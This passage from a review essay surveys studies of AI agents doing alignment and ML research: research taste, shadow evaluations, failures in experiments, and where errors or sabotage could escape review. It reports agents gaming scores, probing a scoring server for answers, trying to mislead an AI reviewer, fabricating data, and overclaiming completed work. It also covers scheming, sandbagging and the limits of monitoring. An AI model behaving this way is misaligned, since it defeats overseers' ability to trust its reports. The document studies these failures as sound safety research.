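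The survey of earlier methods seems the most likely reason for that. Before the August agents proposed anything, four other agents had summarized the known remedies for the failure in question. An agent that knew these remedies may have had little to gain from a researcher's suggestion. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same basic mechanism. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help, because both groups had read the same literature.

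Convergence may also have been more harmful on some problems than on others. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one kind of training, and 95% of those for power seeking used another. Each was the dominant approach in the literature. If the standard approach is good, little is lost when every agent tries it. The April agents had less to guide them, so converging on self-training could have made them miss better ideas.

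The form of the directions could matter too. In early trials for the April study, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Agents that worked from this pool did much worse than those given vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents had committed to them before finding out. The August agents could drop a bad idea, which would have limited the damage.

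Luck may also explain part of the April result. Each side had only one team, and agents within a team read each other's findings, so the nine agents don't count as nine independent tries.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues use their results to question whether agents need taste. If taste only means picking directions that end up scoring well, they say, diversity may be enough. That may hold for a problem with a score, but in both studies people had already fixed the question, and the "directions" were approaches to it. The comparisons are therefore about proposing hypotheses, and provide no evidence on whether an agent would have chosen to study weak-to-strong supervision.

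### Judging alignment proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), another Anthropic project, is the closest test of that choice. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to say which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for the researchers. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

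To build the test, Baig and colleagues turned proposals from a research fellowship into broad questions, such as what research would help when defenses do well on benchmarks but fail in use. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals in response. Ten safety researchers scored these, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test uses pairs of proposals where a researcher felt confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

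The filtering was necessary because the researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident preferences after discussion, and rose further for pairs with large score gaps. The 77% therefore applies to cases that at least one expert found clear. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had the resources to reach a considered opinion. This objection has some support, since the researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions.

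Some of the models' mistakes came from taking the question too literally. They focused on how well a proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Taking questions too literally would be a serious weakness in an agent that chooses its own, because a good researcher sometimes has to notice that the question is wrong.

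In TASTE, the correct answer is the proposal that one confident researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which one the field would learn more from. If safety researchers share a bias, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, a model could get a perfect score by sharing it too. The model also only chooses between two proposals, each written in response to a question someone else supplied.

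The evidence is therefore strongest for prediction, especially when the models are trained for it and the ideas have a benchmark score. There is also decent evidence that agents can propose sound experiments, though mostly fairly obvious ones. There is very little evidence that they can choose good questions, and none of these studies had an agent choose an alignment question and then checked whether it was worth asking.

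Kanke suggests a test that would come closer to measuring whether agents can choose questions and hypotheses, in which agents and human researchers each get a fixed budget to spend on their own proposals. For alignment questions, someone would still have to judge afterwards which budget was better spent. The researchers in TASTE barely agreed on which proposals were better until they had discussed them.

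## Whether agents can test, doubt and judge their own results

To find out whether a hypothesis is true, a researcher has to design a test the hypothesis could fail, think about any odd results, and decide when the evidence is good enough. Seeing how agents handle these steps requires giving them a question with no fixed route to an answer and reading closely what they produce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for two machine learning questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

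### How a shadow evaluation works

In a shadow evaluation, researchers who have written a paper but not yet published it review an agent's answer to the paper's central question as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

Other groups have sent agents' papers to conferences for blind review, but Kirgis and colleagues distrust this method. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the acceptances.

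One question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's persona (its stable ways of behaving) can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent also had to test whether adjusting the traits changed some behavior that the agent hadn't trained.

The other came from Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as medical or financial records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new records differ from the examples it has seen. The agent had to design an alarm that detected these drops without the right answers for the new records and ignored harmless changes. It also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

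Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing credits, and full access to the web. Each could delegate work to helper agents and get reviews from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a helper that saw only the finished paper. People stepped in to fix a bug in OpenClaw, add the sixth day, and ask for more readable writing.

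### The TabPFN run from start to finish

The agent started well. Its first hypotheses were about signals inside the model that might change when its accuracy fell, such as how strongly it attended to particular examples. Nguyen thought these hypotheses resembled his own early approaches.

Within fourteen hours the agent had tried and rejected six approaches. It had tested them on real datasets, but with artificial changes. More than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, which was plenty of time to check whether the ideas were wrong or the tests were too weak. Instead, the agent changed its goal to arguing that no such detector could exist, and it never went back to looking for one.

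The agent handled the practical work without help. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Later it repeated its experiments on a second model, and its negative finding seemed to reverse. A positive result would have made a more attractive paper, but it checked the statistics, found an error and kept the negative finding.

This is the study's clearest case of an agent doubting a result, but the result contradicted a conclusion the agent had already reached. We don't know whether the agent would have checked as carefully if the same error had supported that conclusion.

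Before this check, the agent had sent its first draft to a panel of AI reviewers. That began ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". Its final self-review included the warning that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Nguyen made the same point in his main criticism, calling the step from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work "a huge leap". The reviews had identified the fault, but the agent responded to criticism of this kind by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It submitted the final draft with two hours left and 59% of its budget unspent.

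The paper had two negative findings. The alarm can't detect a change in which the records look the same but their right answers are different. This hardly needs an experiment, because the alarm's only input is the records. Signals from inside TabPFN also did no better than methods that work on any model.

The agent also proposed its own general alarm. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought it was either identical to a published method or a fraction of another.

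He also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tested really don't work. Its individual results were therefore probably right, but it drew the wrong conclusion from them. That would be a worrying habit in alignment research, where a safety assessment may rest largely on tests that found nothing wrong.

### The grades and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong reject. David Africa, who had argued a few months earlier that judgment is the bottleneck in alignment research, gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a reject.

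Most of Africa's objections were about the experiments' design. The agent seemed to have picked its five main traits by hand. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so the method could appear to work even if the model had changed little beyond its word choice. The agent compared its changes to the weights with random ones, but Africa pointed out that it also needed a control with ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions. Without that control, fine-tuning of any kind might explain some of the pattern. The secure-code model ruled out a similar explanation in the emergent misalignment study.

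The personas agent did run one good control, in which it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own. The result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent dropped that claim.

The agent also found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it broadly misaligned, which interested Africa. But he thought the agent failed to produce emergent misalignment or reward hacking at all largely because its datasets were small. The null result would have meant much more if the agent had first shown that its setup could produce emergent misalignment.

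Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's program for running agents. The agent had the same time and money, and a loop restarted it with a new review whenever it stopped early. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments or writing. The Claude agents had the opposite problem and spent only $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

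GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset with naturally occurring changes, a clear improvement. It also preregistered its hypotheses and honestly reported a negative finding. But its experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no novel contribution. The published expert reviews cover only the two Claude papers, so this verdict is the team's own.

### The failures by stage

Kirgis and colleagues name five kinds of failure: misjudging what makes research publishable, responding unimaginatively to flaws in the design, sticking with dead ends, using time and money badly, and drifting from instructions. The table below groups the evidence from the two Claude runs by research stage.

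| Stage | What went well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People supplied it | People supplied it |
| Forming hypotheses | First ideas were close to the authors' own | Later ideas grew narrower as earlier ones failed |
| Designing controls | A fair test of a rival method | Artificial or hand-picked data, a circular measure, a missing comparison |
| Implementing and running | All the engineering | Unspent budgets; papers over the page limit |
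| Noticing anomalies | Caught a false reversal and five misreports by helper agents | Took early failures as final |
| Deciding what the result shows and whether it matters | Dropped unsupported claims and stated limits openly | Overgeneralized from failures; submitted papers that their own reviewer had rejected |

The engineering went better than the team's colleagues had predicted. In a survey before the main runs, nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but neither agent did. Seven expected selective reporting, but the team read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them. Some collaborators felt that settling so early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but the team's definition covered only attempts to get a high score with an unsupported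 claim.

### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Each grader also had his own answer to the question. Africa says the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which a blind reviewer could not have said. His earlier argument about judgment gave him another reason to expect this kind of failure.

The team also has views on AI systems that improve themselves. According to the paper, some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Two of the team's leaders acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for their position on the subject.

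The setup may also have made the agents' papers worse. The agents had to write a paper and could not report failure instead, which may be why the TabPFN agent turned its failures into a general negative claim. The bug in OpenClaw also forced 14 restarts in that run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, since the two runs failed in similar ways.

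The rejections seem fairly reliable, since AI reviewers with no paper of their own to defend made many of the same criticisms. The surveyed colleagues' median estimate had been a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, so failure was likely but not certain.

The coauthors disagree about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they became locked into an early view. Starting a new copy of the agent that hasn't seen the failed attempts might help if the first was locked in, but probably won't if the agent lacks creativity.

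The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. As of late 2026, no shadow evaluation of any later model appears to have been published.

### How often agents' experiments fall short

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied 117 papers written by three agents. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, and came up with and tested the idea for each paper itself. The agents used somewhat older models than those in the shadow evaluation. The researchers compared every paper with its code and logs.

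| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of experiments planned | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Paper contradicts its own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Paper has false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments don't match the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the papers would get into a top conference, mainly because their experiments were weak. A typical one used a single small dataset or a single model when the claim needed several. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones.

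Codex was the most honest of the three, partly because it attempted less. It often called its papers pilot studies, so its claims were accurate, but the evidence for them was thin. When it was given eight newer chips instead of one, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10, which suggests that computing power wasn't limiting it.

These results make the clean record in the shadow evaluation less reassuring. Claude Code's papers contradicted their own code or results 31% of the time. At that rate, two papers would both be clean 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). Two clean papers therefore can't establish that Opus 4.8 is more honest than its predecessor, though it may well be. In an earlier benchmark that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases that researchers inspected.

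Zhang and colleagues also tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the tools that the agents in the shadow evaluation used. It reads only the paper. On 200 human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, it would have accepted 76% of those the conference accepted and 52% of those it rejected. About 32% of submissions get in, so the chance that a paper is good enough, given that the tool accepts it, is:

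(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 41%

A favorable review therefore raises the chance only from 32% to 41%. In the shadow evaluation, this tool was the most lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. The other reviewers were much more critical, but both agents gave this tool's verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

All these verdicts depend on someone's opinion of a paper. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) avoided this in *ResearchGym* by scoring agents automatically. They took five prominent papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and left the data, the older methods and the scoring scripts. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones.

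An agent built on GPT-5 managed this in one of 15 runs. It completed only 26.5% of the smaller tasks on average, and its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues found it impatient and overconfident in weak hypotheses. Yet in its one successful run, it also beat the withheld method, which came from a paper highlighted by a leading conference. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly capable but unreliable.

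GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the success rate is out of date. The unevenness between runs may matter more, because a developer needs a score to pick out the one good run, and the agents' own judgment is not yet much help when there isn't one.

### Noticing what nobody asked about

The best example of an agent noticing something on its own comes from Amazon. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used agents for twelve weeks to improve two systems behind Amazon's book recommendations. In one system, the agent tried to predict a customer's next purchase from data on which books people buy together. This data covered only about 17% of the catalog, and the engineers' version had left out the other books.

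The agent noticed the gap during an experiment on something else. It proposed placing the missing books by their text, wrote the code, and increased coverage 5.8-fold in one round. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its instructions didn't mention coverage as a goal.

The agent could see the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. Chandran and colleagues think that without those statistics it would have kept working on the 17% indefinitely. Because the gap was a known kind of limitation and didn't contradict what the agent believed, finding it took initiative but less skepticism than seeing that an experiment has gone wrong.

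In the second system, the agent had to sort books into coherent groups. It found that it could raise the score by making the groups smaller, until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing. People had to add a rule to stop this, because the agent never questioned whether the score was the right one.

The biggest changes of direction in both systems came from outside the agent doing the experiments. A person made them in the second system, while in the first a separate AI critic stepped in whenever progress stalled. At one point the critic told the research agent that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. Over the next three rounds, the share of purchases predicted rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

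This somewhat supports the idea that agents get stuck on one approach, since another AI model could find an alternative. The agents in the shadow evaluation could have started helpers with no memory of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The evidence is only suggestive, because Chandran and colleagues didn't run the same campaign without the critic, and the critic always had a score to work with.

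In robotics experiments described in *Agon* (2026), the agent overlooked obvious problems. A robot never touched its target in 1,280 trials, but the system recorded every trial as normal. Videos showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air, but the agent used the videos as evidence that the run was valid. A grading scheme in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) distinguishes having the data, presenting it, spotting the important signal in it, and explaining what the signal means. By that scheme, the agent had the videos and presented them but missed the signal.

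Agon's developers believe their system has no internal sense of what a normal result looks like. That claim would be too broad if applied to all agents, since the TabPFN agent did question a surprising reversal. But that agent had a definite conclusion that the reversal contradicted. An agent that hasn't said what it expects may have more trouble recognizing a surprise.

*InquiTree* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Researchers occasionally gave agents plausible but false results and checked whether the agents asked to redo the study. Even without a longer investigation to distract them, many models caught the false results only about half the time, roughly chance. During an investigation they could do worse, perhaps because they were trying to reconcile all the evidence.

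Agents seem better at finding faults in code. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), they reported several errors in the setup their operator had given them, including a checking program that crashed because parts of it were blank. They also gamed the score four times, but in two of those cases they described the trick in their own reports before the operator found it.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that agents should keep a register of unexplained observations instead of deleting them. This would preserve the anomalies an agent notices, but it wouldn't help with the robot videos, which the agent thought were normal.

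### Acting on a correct judgment

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* examined 100 research tasks and found that agents often recognize that a result is weak but do nothing about it. When they found a broken baseline, they left it broken, though a human researcher would have to fix it before publishing. When they named the result that would prove their hypothesis wrong, many chose one that was practically impossible to get. Others ran tests that their hypothesis could not fail.

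The shadow evaluation fits this pattern. The agents' own reviewer warned them repeatedly, and its warnings were largely correct. But the agents gave serious criticisms about as much weight as minor ones, and fixed what was easy to fix. A developer might solve part of this by not letting an agent continue until it has dealt with the main objection. That would require a reviewer, human or AI, that can reliably identify the main objection.

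People may also learn very little from a correct result. For *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, assessed five papers by agents. They gave high marks for correctness, averaging 4.4 and 3.8, but only 2.6 and 2.0 for how far the findings would apply elsewhere. In 19 of 20 reviews, they thought the main answer was partly predictable from the experiment's design. The TabPFN agent's first finding had the same weakness.

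The largest recent experiment ran on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, between August and November 2026. People chose broad themes and set budgets, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and published 936 studies. Two AI judges compared 202 of these with recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, the agents' papers scored 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigor, compared with 7.00 for the human papers, and 9.32 for how well the claims matched the evidence, compared with 7.23. The human papers scored slightly higher for novelty and significance.

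These scores are much more favorable to agents than those in the earlier studies, perhaps partly because the models are newer. The agents also criticized one another's plans and often publicly retracted mistaken claims before publishing. But the AI ratings of novelty and significance were based on text, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, and Zhang and colleagues found that judges who read only the text are too generous to agents. The study it covers reported the same problem. When reviewers relied on the manuscript alone, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code. Running the code caught flaws that the AI reviewers had missed.

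The human papers and the agents' papers differed much more in originality than in their novelty scores. 89% of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. People also had to go through the 936 studies afterwards to decide which results deserved attention.

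## Where an error or deliberate sabotage would escape notice

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the stages that benchmarks leave out, while Anthropic's researchers hope that a fixed score can replace fallible reviewers. Both arguments mostly concern agents that are trying to do the research well, or at least to score well. A scheming agent that wanted the research to fail could do harm at any stage, including routine coding. On this view, the danger of a harmful act depends on how likely people are to notice it and how much relies on it.

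In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith compares a developer to an employer reviewing an employee's work. A review that catches careless mistakes, or work done only to earn a good appraisal, may fail against an employee who wants the company to collapse, because that employee will look for faults that stay hidden long after the review. Scientists have a good record of evaluating each other's work, but Carlsmith points out that physicists and biologists have rarely had to allow for much sabotage.

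A scheming agent could also do harm by withholding its best ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Even reviewers who can reliably tell good research from bad could miss this, because they can judge only the work the agent gives them.

In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he finds it plausible that the first models to match top human alignment researchers won't be scheming either. But a developer who can't rule out scheming has to review the models' research as though they might be scheming.

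### Judging the work or the worker

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. Someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook could work through its claims or ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most people do some of each. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same alibi would be very weak evidence if the suspect were a superintelligence, which could invent it.

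Reviewers of human research usually have good evidence about how the work was done, and they know that most of their colleagues are trying to get the right answer. They have less evidence of this kind about agents, so they have to judge a result from the work itself.

Developers can learn more about an agent by studying how its behavior carries over from easy problems to harder ones. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an agent on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to predict how it will do on level 3. Carlsmith expects such studies to be very informative about honest agents. But a schemer could do good work on every problem people can check and bad work on the rest, so developers who suspect scheming have to rely mainly on the output.

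Some outputs are much easier to judge than others. The easiest come from what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, where the main question is whether a metric improved. In "normal science", reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether its interpretation fits the data, and they can run further experiments. He puts the emergent misalignment study in this group. People can evaluate "conceptual research" only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting, where experts often keep disagreeing. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because its predictions could be tested.

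In alignment, conceptual research includes defining threats, formalizing concepts and building safety cases. Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting sound empirical research than sound conceptual research from an AI that may be scheming. Even so, he finds the idea of relying on schemers scary and thinks developers should first look for another plan.

Carlsmith's categories don't match the six stages, because an ordinary experiment also contains choices that no further experiment will settle soon. Anyone can rerun the secure-code control condition, but it is much harder to show that the team should have been studying something else that month. At the end of a project, someone has to combine varied evidence into an estimate of risk, which is why Carlsmith says that a safety case is partly conceptual. The third view therefore doesn't remove the concern about the missing stages, which contain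 much of the work that people find hardest to check.

Developers may not get a second try after a flawed safety case, so it matters how involved people still are in the research. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated research safe or good. He doesn't think developers need to go that far to benefit from agents. People could let the research run and intervene only when they find a problem. This wouldn't slow the agents down, but it would protect only against problems people can find.

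### The six stages compared

The table below rates how easily a bad choice at each stage could escape notice and how much damage it could do. The ratings are judgments based on the arguments and cases above. Nobody has measured them, and a reasonable reader might change several.

| Stage | Example of a bad choice | Does it leave something to inspect? | Is the better alternative visible? | How much depends on it? | Would later work expose it? |
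|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Studying refusals for a year without asking whether the model acts differently when it suspects a test | Partly: the agenda, but not what the agent left off it | Rarely | Every study in the program | Only if someone outside the program asks |
| Forming hypotheses | Attributing good behavior to honesty without considering that the model recognized the test | Yes, the hypotheses in the paper | Sometimes, to an expert | One study, and any that adopt its explanation | Fairly likely, when a prediction fails |
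| Designing controls | Leaving out a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning | Yes, the comparisons in the paper | Often, to an expert | Usually one study's conclusion | Likely, if someone runs the missing comparison |
| Implementing and running | Filtering out garbled answers in a way that also removes misaligned ones | Yes, if the code, data and logs survive | Usually | One study, or dozens that share the code | Likely, if someone rebuilds the experiment independently |
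| Noticing anomalies | Reading an odd transcript and never reporting it | Only if the raw transcripts survive | No | Possibly nothing, possibly the whole assessment | Only if the oddity recurs and someone else notices |
| Deciding what the result shows and whether it matters | Treating ten tests with a shared assumption as independent | Yes, a written argument | Partly, since experts disagree | The decision to deploy | Perhaps only after deployment |

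An unreported anomaly is the hardest of these to inspect, because the finished paper looks the same as if nothing odd had happened. When the insecure-code model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, an agent could have dismissed this as a noisy answer to a vague question. The agent's paper on how models describe themselves might still have been good, and reviewers would have had no reason to ask about the rating.

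A poor choice of question also doesn't show in the results, but an outsider can look for one by comparing the research agenda, which may be only a few pages long, with their own list of worries. The larger danger is that the choice can affect a whole program. If nobody in a program asks whether models recognize when they are being tested, every study it produces may be careful and correct, and the program will still miss the problem.

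The final judgment is easy to find, since it may be a single document that people read closely, but it is hard to check. Two experts may disagree about whether the evidence justifies deployment and have no experiment that could settle the question in time. This stage also has the most direct consequences.

Implementation does well in the table because people can rerun code and compare the result with a known answer. But agents may write more code than anyone can read. Mistakes can also spread through shared tools. If fifty studies use the same faulty script to decide whether an answer is misaligned, they may appear to confirm each other. Rerunning the script will give the same wrong answer, so someone has to write a new script, without copying the old one, to find the error.

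### How sabotage differs from honest error

The rating for implementation probably falls the most if errors might be deliberate. Carlsmith says his review process might catch an employee's innocent bugs but miss ones the employee was trying to hide. An innocent bug can push a result in any direction and often causes a crash or an absurd number, while a saboteur would want a bug that produces a plausible result.

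Some honest errors look plausible as well. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting for each. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, using the list of experiments from the launch script rather than the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

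Nothing suggests that the agent did this on purpose, but the check alone would have falsely reassured a reviewer either way. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have revealed the gap without anyone having to judge the agent's intent.

Sabotage may be almost impossible to tell apart from honest failure when an agent chooses research questions and forms hypotheses. An agent that steers a program away from a promising question looks like one with mediocre taste, which today's agents often have. So does an agent that proposes five dull hypotheses and withholds a good one. A reviewer can reject the dull hypotheses but won't notice the missing one without having thought of it independently.

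Honest failures to notice an anomaly are less dangerous when the anomaly recurs, as long as the misses are independent. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 transcripts and five contain the same odd behavior. If an honest agent has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one, it will miss all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), whereas an agent that is hiding the behavior will leave out all five every time. But an agent that doesn't know the behavior is odd would also miss all five. The robotics agent made this kind of mistake when it treated videos of grippers closing on empty air as valid runs.

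A person who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts out of the 1,000 has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five that contain the behavior (1 − 0.9⁵). This chance is the same whatever the agent's motives, provided the person gets the original transcripts and makes the random selection, but the person must also recognize the behavior as odd.

Independent honest mistakes may partly cancel out, because some make systems look too safe and others make them look too dangerous, but a saboteur can push every result the same way. Honest errors with a common cause can do this too, so correlated evidence is a problem even without scheming.

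Reading an agent's private reasoning may not show whether it intended to deceive. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, models that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive. Typically, the model reasons only that it will now summarize what it has done, then writes a false summary. The post leaves open whether the model intends to deceive or has a habit that results in deception.

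### Cheating in Anthropic's two studies

The cheating that researchers have observed so far is mostly reward hacking. In the April study of automated alignment researchers, Wen and colleagues found four kinds, none of which they had predicted. They don't say how often the agents cheated.

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. On the math task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label solutions without using the weak teacher. For the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from many language models to avoid giving away clues. The agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models gave more correct answers.

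Others exploited chance by training models from many random starting points (seeds), keeping the best-scoring model, and using it to train the next generation. They could do this because they had unlimited access to the scoring server.

The server also revealed the answers indirectly. If an agent changed only one prediction, a rise in the score meant the new prediction was right. Agents used this to recover the correct labels for the five test examples they were least sure about.

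Finally, some agents ran the code solutions they were supposed to judge. This bypassed the weak teacher, which defeated the purpose of the experiment. Programmers are normally right to run code they are judging, so a reviewer who didn't know that purpose would see nothing wrong.

Wen and colleagues patched the environment, but the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and kept cheating. Testing on harder problems didn't always expose the shortcuts either. In math and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on problems from outside the training set. The researchers therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

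In the August study, Chen and colleagues identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' work, including their reasoning, in chunks and rated each one from 1 to 5 for suspicion. A rating of 4 or more counted as an attempt to cheat, even if the attempt failed or the agent gave it up. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged cases in full.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent reran the same model hoping for a lucky score. Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. Some cases fall into more than one category. None of the 39 methods won, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

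People also have the bad habit of rerunning an experiment until the number looks good. The attempts to mislead the reviewer are more troubling because the agent was trying to hide a plan it knew broke the rules. In one, the agent considered varying the wording of banned training data so that it could defend the data as a general pattern. This still isn't evidence of scheming, since pursuit of a higher score explains it without any longer-term goal.

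The 2.4% covers only what the monitor caught. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that reviewed the flagged cases, so its review may have been too lenient on reasoning like its own. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation or select favorable runs. At the observed rate, about four of the roughly 160 methods for each of the ten alignment failures were suspect. That is manageable when someone checks the winning method carefully, but less so if agents build on everything that scored well.

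### Claiming to have finished

Researchers can also look for misconduct by giving agents tasks that have no honest solution. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) explains that any success an agent reports on such a task must come from an unintended shortcut, so nobody has to decide whether a suspiciously good result might be real.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) sets 33 research tasks in which the right response is to say that the task can't be completed. For example, an agent might receive an empty data file, or instructions to use a service for which it has no access key. Human annotators judged 231 runs by seven models and found misconduct in 36, or about 16%. The paper's headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs that were poorly done but involved no misconduct.

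When data was missing, all seven models made some up, though they often admitted it. In one case the file contained nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, described the vibration and temperature of four machines that didn't exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule. This was its only case of misconduct in 33 tasks, the fewest of any model, while Kimi had 12.

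In another case, a series of flame-speed measurements contained a sudden jump that went against the expected physics. Kimi noticed the jump, split the data there and presented it as evidence of two kinds of combustion. It gave four physical explanations but never considered a measurement error. An agent that treated an odd alignment result this way would mislead its readers even though it reported the anomaly.

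The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports a similar case that arose by accident. A configuration mistake had made a cyber evaluation impossible, and a model went as far as running code on an outside service in its attempts to cheat.

Agents also make false claims when tasks are difficult but possible. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts misleading statements by type and finds that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated the agent's success. One agent said "All changes are in place" after updating one part of a web page. The controls the user needed elsewhere on the page still worked the old way. The software built without errors, so a quick check would have seemed to confirm the claim.

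Lee and colleagues looked for the same problem in research. Scientists, nearly all of them with ties to US national laboratories, each suggested a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions it would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, in 85 its reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 (about half of all papers) it claimed work the agent had never done.

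A paper failed the check if it broke even one rule, so it could fail over a fairly minor slip. But 104 papers would still have failed if the check had required them to meet only 90% of the rules. The newest models did much better. GPT-6 Astra made a false claim of completed work in one of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 in two, compared with nine for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its record needs an independent check.

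Misleading reports about how much was checked matter for alignment research because much of it consists of looking for problems and reporting that there were none. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted. If an agent read most of the transcripts from a safety test but claimed to have read them all, it could have missed the only one that showed a problem.

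More automated review won't necessarily catch fabricated or unsupported claims. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems passed an automated review, and people then found such claims among the accepted papers.

### Whether scores invite misconduct

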